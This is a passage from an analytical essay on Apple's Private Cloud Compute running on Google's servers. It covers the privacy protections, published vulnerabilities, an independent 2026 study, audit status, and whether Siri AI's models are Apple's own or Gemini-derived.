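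3. The phone encrypts the request for the approved server. Computers along the way, including Google's network equipment, can pass the request on but cannot read it.

4. A relay run by another company forwards it. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the contents, while the PCC servers see the contents but not the address. A gateway checks the one-time token.

5. The server decrypts the request inside protected hardware, and the model writes an answer.

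6. The answer goes back to the phone, and the server deletes the request. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no encryption method can force a server to forget what it has read. Deletion depends on the software, so the check in step 2 matters more than any other.

The tokens in step 1 protect privacy only if Apple can't recognise them later, so Apple signs them without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. Suppose Apple publishes the numbers n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. The phone wants a signature on the token 5. It picks a random number, say 2, and sends Apple the remainder when 5 × 2³ = 40 is divided by 33, which is 7. Apple calculates 7⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides this by its random number and gets 14, the same signature Apple would have produced for 5. Anyone can check it, since 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by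 33.

Apple has seen only the number 7, which could have stood for many other tokens. When the phone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, Apple can tell that both are genuine but not which phone they came from. The real system uses very large numbers and adds further safeguards.

### The protected hardware

Step 5 relies on confidential computing, which prevents a server's operator from reading data while the server is processing it. Normally, the host software can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Three technologies restrict this access on the Google servers.

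Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a virtual machine on the main processor. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* explains that TDX isolates the virtual machine, encrypts its memory and provides attestations. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* adds that one register records what the virtual machine contained at the start, and others record each later step of the start-up.

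Nvidia's version extends the protection to the graphics processors, where a large model does most of its calculation. Apple uses the Blackwell generation. Nvidia's technology also encrypts data as it travels between the main processor and the graphics processors.

Titan is a security chip that Google designed and builds into its data centre servers. It helps ensure that the server starts correctly, before any virtual machine exists.

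Apple has added its own precautions inside the virtual machines. A separate process is the first to read incoming network data, the step where an attack would most likely begin. The server restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which limits how long an intruder could remain. The keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

### The hardware ledger and two roots of trust

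A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip signed it, but not where the chip is or what someone may have attached to it on the way to the data centre. Apple therefore keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware used for PCC, which means Apple can add entries but cannot quietly change or remove them. An attacker could not simply connect a doctored server with a real Intel chip and wait for Siri requests, because the server would be missing from the ledger. Apple did not say in its June post whether outsiders could inspect the ledger.

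Apple also requires two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. A root of trust is the part of a system that everything else relies on, usually a chip with a secret key. Someone who stole the keys behind Intel's attestations could fake an Intel attestation but would still need to fake a second one, perhaps from Google's Titan. Apple hasn't said which vendors it pairs for which components.

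How much this helps depends on the attack. If each root had a 1% chance of failing in a given year (an invented figure) and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.01%. But an intruder with a server on a workbench could attack both roots at once, so the failures would be related.

The treatment of the host is more unusual. In an ordinary confidential computing setup, the customer assumes that the host may be hostile and protects only the virtual machine. Apple and Google made the host subject to attestation too. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, explained this at an industry conference in June, as Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reported. He presented a scale with four levels:

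| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly company policies |
| 1 | Sealed inference systems that outsiders can audit, with tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Public verification of the software, anonymous access, no targeting of individuals |
| 3 | Defences against side channels and tampered hardware, with as little trust as possible in the cloud provider |

The top level closely matches what Apple says it has built, which is unsurprising because Apple devised the scale. The scale is still useful for seeing how much most cloud AI services rely on policy.

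### What users still have to trust

Above all, users have to trust Apple. Apple decides which software its devices will accept, and a release with a hidden copying function would pass the phone's check if Apple had approved it. The public log makes this risky for Apple, since researchers could find the function, though not necessarily quickly. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple publishes the source code of only some components, and that researchers cannot build the programs from source to confirm that they match.

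Users also rely on the relay operator and Apple not to combine what they know. If someone includes their own name and address in a question, the server has access to them even if the token is anonymous.

A side channel reveals information through a computer's behaviour, such as how long a calculation takes or which areas of memory it uses. Encrypting the memory doesn't hide these patterns, so someone in control of the host could observe them without reading the protected data directly. Apple says it does not "rely solely" on confidential computing against such attacks. It treats everything from the firmware to the applications as software that must be trustworthy, and applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all of it. If this works, nobody has the control of the host that many of these attacks need, but the side channels still exist.

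Physical access is harder to deal with. In the autumn of 2025, researchers including Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech showed that confidential computing from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can fail if an attacker can physically handle the server. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes the research. The latest attack, TEE.fail, which Schneier (2025) discusses in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, is cheap and quick, but the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's core. Google's servers for Apple use two of the three affected technologies.

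Apple's June post doesn't name TEE.fail. The attested host should make the software half of the attack harder, and the ledger should make it harder to bring in a machine prepared elsewhere. Neither would help much against people with lasting physical access to a server already on the ledger. Against them, users depend on Google's guards, locks and staff checks, which their phones can't verify.

Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, argued in April that confidential computing has more known vulnerabilities every year and that its attestation systems don't work at scale. But it praised PCC for going further than earlier systems, because Apple publicly logs every production release and devices check the log. The criticism applies more strongly to PCC now, because Apple has since extended the system to Intel and Nvidia hardware.

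Apple's own software has had faults too. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a researcher at Sentry Security found a way to plant files on a PCC server during start-up and redirect its activity logs. The logs contained details such as prompt length and answer speed, but the article doesn't list prompt text among them. More worryingly, a manipulated server could look the same as a clean one, because attestation covered the installed software but not the planted files.

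Apple paid the researcher $150,000 and fixed the flaw in a PCC release that MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) identifies as 5E290.3. According to the official description, an attacker would need a privileged position in the network, and the researcher tested the attack only in the research environment Apple provides. The record dates from May, before the expansion. The case is good evidence that outside inspection works, and also that an attestation gives no assurance about anything it doesn't measure.

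Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what happens if Google must comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. If the protections work, Google has no readable requests to hand over. But a government might demand access to the machines instead of the data, and what happens then would depend on the country. Apple and Google have not disclosed which of Google's regions they use.

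### The audit record

Apple said in June that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of protections during the summer preview. It did not say which protections were missing at the start. People who tried Siri AI in the summer betas may therefore have sent requests to servers that lacked some of the protections described above.

Apple does not seem to have announced since then that the work is finished. Siri AI left the preview in September, so Apple may have completed it by then and simply not said so. The other promises are in much the same state:

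| Apple's promise in June | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full protections phased in over the summer | No known announcement of completion |
| Technical talk later in June | Krstić gave it |
| All binaries published for inspection | No known announcement for the Google servers |
| Security guide updated to cover Google Cloud | Apple expanded the guide in July, but no entry in the contents list named Google Cloud |
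| Research tools and access to live servers | No known announcement |

The guide's July contents still described the hardware as "custom-built", which fits Apple's servers but not Google's. ConductAtlas detected another change on 14 August and rated it minor. Apple had promised the Google update for "later this year", so it is not yet late.

The missing research tools matter more for Google's servers than they would for Apple's. Since 2024, researchers have been able to download PCC software and run it on a Mac, in the virtual environment that Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. They can also alter the software to see how its behaviour changes. A Mac contains neither Intel's TDX nor Nvidia's protected graphics processors, so it can't fully reproduce the Google servers. Researchers will need the access to live machines that Apple has promised through its bug bounty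 programme.

No outside audit of the Google servers appears to be public. The closest is Ernst & Young's 2026 SOC 3 audit report on PCC, which concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Ernst & Young signed the report on 25 June, after the Google announcement, but it covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026.

The audit's scope also excludes Google's servers. The audit examined how Apple prepares servers for use. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part before a server receives its certificate, and each server must pass five checks, including one that confirms it contains authentic, untampered Apple silicon. Nvidia and Intel hardware is outside this process, and Google is not among the subcontractors, so a later audit would cover Google's servers only if Apple widened the scope. Even for Apple's servers, the auditors gave no opinion on the AI services and did not examine the physical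 security that Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide. They wrote the report for Apple, certain security researchers and business customers, and accept no responsibility to other readers.

NCC Group's *Public Report* describes a security assessment done for Google in the spring of 2025. It covered Confidential Space, a related Google Cloud system that also uses Intel TDX. The assessment is somewhat relevant to the technology, but Apple's system has different software and did not yet exist on Google Cloud at the time.

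### The 2026 study of Private Cloud Compute

In May 2026, Dittmar and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany published the most thorough independent study of PCC so far. They ran all their tests before the expansion, so the results apply to Apple's own servers and an older model.

The researchers turned off protections on a Mac mini to watch the system's internal programs communicate, then confirmed their findings on a special iPhone that Apple lends to security researchers. The devices used the protocol Apple had published, but users got no notice when a request left the device, and no setting kept all processing local. On macOS 15.4, proofreading happened on the Mac, while summarising a text required PCC. In Mail, the local model produced the automatic previews, and only the separate Summarise command and suggested replies used PCC. These results don't match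 the researchers' statement that enabling Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC.

Their main privacy finding concerns the one-time tokens. Each contains a number, the nonce, which the standard behind the design requires to be random. Apple calculates it instead:

nonce = SHA256(long-lived token ‖ salt)

SHA256 produces a fingerprint, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and the salt is an extra value stored with each one-time token. Anyone who has the long-lived token and the salt can repeat the calculation and recognise the one-time tokens made from that long-lived token. They could then tell which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was. Apple sends the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token only to the server that processes the request, so an outsider would first have to break into a server.

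The link is meant to let Apple's servers check whether a one-time token came from a particular long-lived one. But when the researchers swapped tokens between two Macs, their requests still went through. The servers were not making the check, although Apple had documented that they did, so users were bearing a small privacy risk for no benefit.

Other faults mainly affected Apple's ability to prevent abuse. The researchers could use a one-time token two to five times and obtain six long-lived tokens in a row from one device. The servers also did not verify the signature on the long-lived token. The researchers reported all their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. Apple has not said whether the Google servers use the same tokens. If they do, the privacy of the link now depends on Google's hardware too.

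The researchers also found in a test that PCC's replies did not depend on their earlier requests, as one would expect if PCC stores nothing. This is only weak evidence, because a server could store every request without changing its answers.

To measure the model's quality, the researchers built their own chat program for PCC and asked the model thousands of multiple-choice questions between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple limits how many requests a device can make, so they had to collect tokens from several devices. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results when the prompt included five worked examples, as Apple's did in 2024. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step without examples, its score was between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the model's scores by 16.7% to 22.8%, and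 the gap to the best models was wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. On some questions, the model repeated its reasoning, typically for about 22 seconds, and never answered.

The researchers then looked for signs of where the model came from. They tested Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley and so decide who dies. The models disagreed on 14. The researchers took these differences as evidence that Apple had trained its own model rather than simply using an existing one like Gemini.

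That conclusion is probably right for the model they tested, but the trolley problems add little evidence for it. Later training can change a model's moral judgements without replacing its original weights, so a modified version of Gemini might also have disagreed with Gemini. The tests would be more interesting on AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's largest model, whose relationship to Gemini is in dispute. A strong resemblance would not prove that the weights came from Google, since distillation could also produce it, but shared mistakes on unusual questions would help narrow down how much of Gemini's behaviour the model has kept.

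## Whether "not built in" is a fair description

TechCentral.ie concluded that Siri AI is a product in its own right, with no Gemini technology directly built in. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. No Google assistant software runs in Siri AI.
2. Siri AI uses none of the models that Google offers its customers.
3. The models it does use are Apple's own.

The conclusion depends on all three points. A company could write its own assistant, avoid every model Google sells, and still run a Gemini model that Google had made only for that company. The most important point is therefore whether the models are Apple's own, and the evidence on it is the most mixed.

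### The assistant software and Google's public models

Federighi's denial that Siri AI contains Google's assistant addressed a view that some people held. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, which defends Apple's account, described confusion since January about whether the iPhone would simply get a port of Google's assistant. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* recalled pundits who had expected a "white label Gemini".

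A better objection is that some Google code runs underneath Siri AI. Google and Apple jointly engineered the host software that starts the servers for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. But that software doesn't help interpret questions or compose answers, so calling it assistant software, or Gemini, would be a stretch.

The claim about Google's public models is harder to check because outsiders can't see which model a server is running, so it rests on Federighi's word. If he was right, Cloud Pro is not a standard Gemini model, which counts against two well-informed guesses. MacStories guessed in an early version of its post on the new models that Cloud Pro was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but left this out of the later version. Jason Cross's view that Cloud Pro is essentially Google's standard model also conflicts with Federighi's denial, unless "essentially" allows for changes Google made for Apple.

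Even if the denial is true, Apple's models could differ only slightly from Google's. Bloomberg Government took Federighi to mean that Apple "relies on Google AI models" but not the same ones Google uses. A short round of extra training would make a Gemini model different from the public version. Neither company has said how different Apple's models are.

### How the sources describe the models

Apple and Google have described the models in several ways since January, and the wording affects how much of them seems to be Google's. These descriptions include the January joint statement and Apple's June article on its research site. *Google Cloud CEO Reveals Gemini-Backed Siri Overhaul Is Coming This Year* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in April on remarks about Siri by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Apple's June press release used another wording, which *Apple’s Next-Generation Apple Intelligence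 Is Built on Google’s Gemini Models* (2026), a post on Technologies.org, called the most consequential detail of the announcement.

| Date | Source | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Joint statement | The next models will be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" |
| April | Kurian, in Abdullahi's report | Gemini technology will help power Siri |
| 8 June | Apple's announcement, as MacRumors reported it | Developed with Google "using the technologies behind the Gemini family" |
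| 8 June | Apple's press release, as Technologies.org reported it | Custom-built in collaboration with Google "and its Gemini models" |
| 8 June | Apple's research article | "Custom-built in collaboration with Google" |
| 10 August | TechCentral.ie | "Developed and optimised by Apple itself" |

In the first description, the models are based on Gemini, while the last credits Apple alone. Apple used three of these descriptions on the same day, so the differences may mean little more than that different people wrote for different readers. They don't necessarily show that the companies changed their plans or that Apple gradually played down Google's part.

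The January wording is the strongest evidence for Google's side. It is the only description in the table that the two companies issued jointly, and it refers to Gemini models, which is more specific than "technology". In the same statement, they wrote that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models".

The statement was a promise about models that Apple presented five months later, so the June documents are better evidence of what the companies built. The term "based on" is also loose and could describe distillation as well as inherited weights.

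AppleInsider also argues in Apple's defense that, although the two companies may have been "deliberately opaque" in January, they clearly said Apple Foundation Models would power Siri. They did, but they also said in the same statement that those models would be based on Gemini, so it doesn't settle who made them. "Apple Foundation Models" is a brand name that Apple could give to a model from any supplier.

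The phrase "developed and optimised by Apple itself" combines a doubtful claim, that Apple itself developed the models, with a well-supported one, that it optimised them. Apple described in its article how it compressed the models and adapted them to particular chips. Simon found that the model on his Mac loads with a small adapter for each task, and that Apple's catalogue lists a draft model, which guesses a few tokens ahead to save time, for 135 different uses. He assumes Apple tunes each feature separately.

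"Developed by Apple itself" goes further than Apple did. In the research article, Apple said that it had built all five models with Google. TechCentral.ie's word "final" makes the claim a little more accurate, since Apple could have completed models that the two companies began together. iDrop News wrote that Apple's models "were built entirely independently of Gemini or any other models", though it said in the next sentence that Google helped to build them. Its description of the models as "cousins of Gemini" is more reasonable, but implies a common ancestor, and neither company has said that there is one.

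"Own" can also refer to control rather than origin. The research firm IDC (2026) wrote that the models, the training data and the privacy architecture "all belong to Apple". This may be true even if Google supplied the starting weights, because a contract can transfer ownership or give Apple permanent rights to them. But the two companies haven't published the contract, and IDC is not a party to it.

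On the present evidence, it is reasonable to call four of the five models Apple's own. Apple reports in its published research that it designed at least two of them. Subramanya described all four as trained on proprietary data and then refined on Gemini's outputs. That description fits models trained by Apple much better than it fits Gemini models. The main doubt is the unexplained origin of the foundation they share.

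### AFM 3 Cloud Pro

Cloud Pro is the hard case, because Subramanya's description of the training did not cover it. According to MacRumors, he said Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes only the word "similar".

Many later accounts omit this distinction. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* and The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google's AI and Nvidia's chips* describe the whole family as distilled. The later version of the MacStories post states that the cloud models are "not 'Gemini' models" and that Apple refined them with data from Google's frontier models, without making an exception for Cloud Pro. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia*, however, reports the refinement only for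 the four smaller models.

The Next Web also reported that all five models are "custom-built for Apple Silicon", Apple's own chips. But Apple's research article says that Apple optimised Cloud Pro for Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's own article says that the largest model runs on Nvidia hardware. The mistake probably comes from Subramanya's statement that "All of these are custom built for Apple Silicon", which was about the other four models. IDC made a different mistake when it said that image generation runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple built its image model for its own chips. That model draws on other Apple models for guidance, so an image request might also involve Cloud Pro, but Apple hasn't said that it does.

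Without a statement about Cloud Pro's training, there are only indirect clues to its origin.

Subramanya's use of "similar" may mean that he was comparing two separate models, since people don't usually call a thing similar to itself. But he could also have used the word to describe a Gemini model that Google had modified for Apple.

The model's quality is a slightly better clue, and it favours a Google origin. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's older server model last winter, Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly outperformed it. By June, Apple was claiming to have a model about as good as Google's best. Adapting a Gemini model would be the easiest way to catch up so fast, but it isn't the only way. AFM 3 Cloud also improved greatly in one year, and it kept a design that Apple had developed itself. Apple's graders found Cloud Pro only about 10% more satisfying than AFM 3 Cloud on text, so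 the gap between them may not be very large.

The choice of Nvidia chips is weak evidence for or against the description. It sets Cloud Pro apart from Apple's other models, but Google has its own AI chips and doesn't need Nvidia's to run Gemini. Marineau-Mes said Apple chose Nvidia because it wanted the company's latest technology.

Apple's statement that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" is more informative. If the foundation was a set of weights, Google supplied the starting weights for either all five models or none, so Cloud Pro can hardly be the only Gemini model. Someone who thinks it is the only one has to read "foundation" as shared data or methods, which is possible but makes Apple's sentence rather misleading.

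Developers outside Apple also read the announcement differently from Apple's defenders. Willison (2026) wrote on the day of WWDC that Apple was licensing "a custom Gemini-derived model". He gave no source, and the description closely matches what Bloomberg had been reporting since the previous autumn.

### Where the Bloomberg figures come from

The best-known figures about the deal come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (5 November 2025), which reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that Google had developed. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people who knew about the private talks. The companies had not yet signed an agreement. A model of that size would have 60 times as many parameters as Core Advanced.

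Other outlets added details from Bloomberg's reporting. Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year* reported that Apple wanted the Gemini model for two of Siri's functions, the summariser and the planner. heise's *New Siri*, which relied on the newsletter of Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, reported that Google had won a contest against Anthropic and that its custom model would run on Apple's AI servers. Because these articles all rely on Bloomberg, they do not independently confirm each other.

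More details available by January make the figures harder to apply to Cloud Pro. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, described two models known inside Apple as versions 10 and 11 of the Apple Foundation Models. The 1.2 trillion parameters belonged to version 10.

| | Version 10, as reported | Version 11, as reported | AFM 3 Cloud Pro, according to Apple |
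|---|---|---|---|
| Software | iOS 26.4 | iOS 27 | iOS 27 |
| Servers | Apple's | Possibly Google's | Google's, with Nvidia chips |
| Parameters | 1.2 trillion | None given | Unpublished |
| Relation to Gemini | A specially modified Gemini model | Not described separately | "Custom-built in collaboration with Google" |

Cloud Pro matches version 11 much better than version 10. The Next Web nevertheless stated as fact in June that Siri runs on a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model in Google Cloud. It appears to have combined the size of one model with the location of the other. Cloud Pro might have 1.2 trillion parameters, but no public source gives good grounds for that or any other number.

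Neither Apple nor Google appears to have confirmed or denied the price or the model's size. Their joint statement in January did confirm the collaboration, as Nusca (2026) correctly reported in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about Apple* claims that Apple also confirmed the payment of roughly $1 billion and the 1.2 trillion parameters in January, but neither figure is in the statement. Federighi's denial in June doesn't contradict Bloomberg, because it covered only Google's public models.

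Bloomberg's record on this story is good but not perfect. It reported the deal with Google two months before the companies announced it. But iDrop News' *Will Siri Really Be ‘Powered by Gemini’?* quotes Gurman as writing in November, "I don't expect either company to ever discuss this partnership publicly". The companies issued a joint statement about ten weeks later. His sources evidently knew a lot about the technical plan and less about how Apple would present it.

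According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the technology news site The Information reported that Apple would fine-tune Google's models, that is, train the finished models further. If Apple did this for Cloud Pro, that model began as a Gemini model, and the claim that Siri AI uses only Apple's own models is false for the hardest requests.

Together, the January statement and the reporting by Bloomberg and The Information make it somewhat more likely than not that Cloud Pro started with Google's weights. But all three predate the model's release, and Apple may have changed its approach. TechCentral.ie's claim that Siri AI does not "simply" run on Google's own model is true either way, but its unqualified statement that Siri AI uses Apple's own models may be wrong if Cloud Pro started with Google's weights.

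### Containing Gemini and depending on Google

A product can contain a company's model and hardly depend on that company. For example, anyone can download Google's open Gemma models, build them into an app and keep using them without dealing with Google again. Siri AI may be closer to the opposite case, a product that depends on Google without containing anything Google made.

If the agreement with Google ended tomorrow, the two on-device models would keep working because their weights are already on people's phones and computers. AFM 3 Cloud and the image model run on Apple's own chips and could continue too, if the contract lets Apple keep them. Cloud Pro would need new servers with Nvidia chips, and Apple would have to extend its privacy protections to them. If Google owns the weights, Apple might also lose the right to run the model. Apple would have to find another teacher model for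 its next generation of models, or do without one.

Little is known for certain about the terms of the deal. The companies call it a "multi-year collaboration" but have not said how many years it covers. Bloomberg reported the price of $1 billion a year. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* says the Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. This fits Apple owning the model and renting the machines it runs on slightly better than it fits Apple renting a Gemini model, but the companies could have structured the payment this way for accounting or tax reasons. The Next Web reported that the contract bars Google from training future models on Apple users' data, but warned that the companies could renegotiate this.

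The joint statement doesn't mention exclusivity. Apple has kept ChatGPT as an option and works with Alibaba in China, so the deal evidently doesn't stop it from connecting other companies' assistants to Siri. It is unknown whether Apple may use another company's models to train or replace its own, or whether Google may sell a similar arrangement to other phone makers.

MacTrast's *Apple’s Upcoming More Capable Siri to Be Powered By Google’s Gemini*, again following Bloomberg, reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to use Google's model only until its own were powerful enough. Apple was reportedly working on a cloud model with 1 trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready as early as 2026. Apple doesn't seem to have announced such a model, but it hasn't published the sizes of its server models, so one of them could be the result of that project.

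Critics doubt that Apple will find it easy to leave. The DeepLearning.AI summary called the deal a retreat from building proprietary AI and a withdrawal from "an immensely costly competition". Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*, a report from the AFP news agency, summed up WWDC as Apple outsourcing key iPhone features to Google. The Next Web noted that Google is both Apple's biggest rival in mobile operating systems and its largest source of search revenue, which makes it an awkward company to rely on.

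Apple's dependence on Google has arguably grown. In 2024 Apple rented Google's chips to train its models, a service it could have bought elsewhere. By 2026 it was also using Gemini's outputs in training and sending its customers' hardest requests to Google's data centres. Both are harder to reverse than renting chips. Apple may also have fewer alternatives than before. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to provide models to Apple because it wanted to develop its own devices.

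But Google depends on Apple as well. heise reported that Google pays Apple at least $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. If Bloomberg's figure is right, Apple pays Google about a twentieth of that for AI. heise also cited the search contracts as one reason Apple chose Google. Google gains so much from being on the iPhone that it would risk a great deal by cutting off Siri. The DeepLearning.AI summary itself called the price inexpensive and said Apple had skilfully played Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against each other.

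Apple has not published the share of requests that Cloud Pro handles, so it is also unclear how much Siri AI depends on Google's servers from day to day. iDrop News guessed in June that Cloud Pro "likely won't be used all that often at this stage". Losing Google's servers would be a nuisance for most users if the share is 1%, but would immediately make Siri AI noticeably worse if it is 30%.

Apple has never directly answered the charge that it depends on Google. In January it said it had chosen Google for quality, after what the joint statement called "careful evaluation". At WWDC, Federighi criticised companies that seemed to be "pursuing AI for the sake of AI", which The Decoder took as a defence of Apple's strategy of licensing model expertise and concentrating on its own chips and privacy. According to heise, Apple had also stressed in late 2025 that it was still investing heavily in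 AI and was open to acquisitions.

This is a decent answer to the charge that Apple gave up on AI, but it doesn't show that Apple could replace Google. The software seems ready for a change of model, given the unannounced interfaces that pdfu found in iOS 27. But Apple would still need a model of similar quality to replace Cloud Pro, and it has not yet shown one that it built without Google's help.
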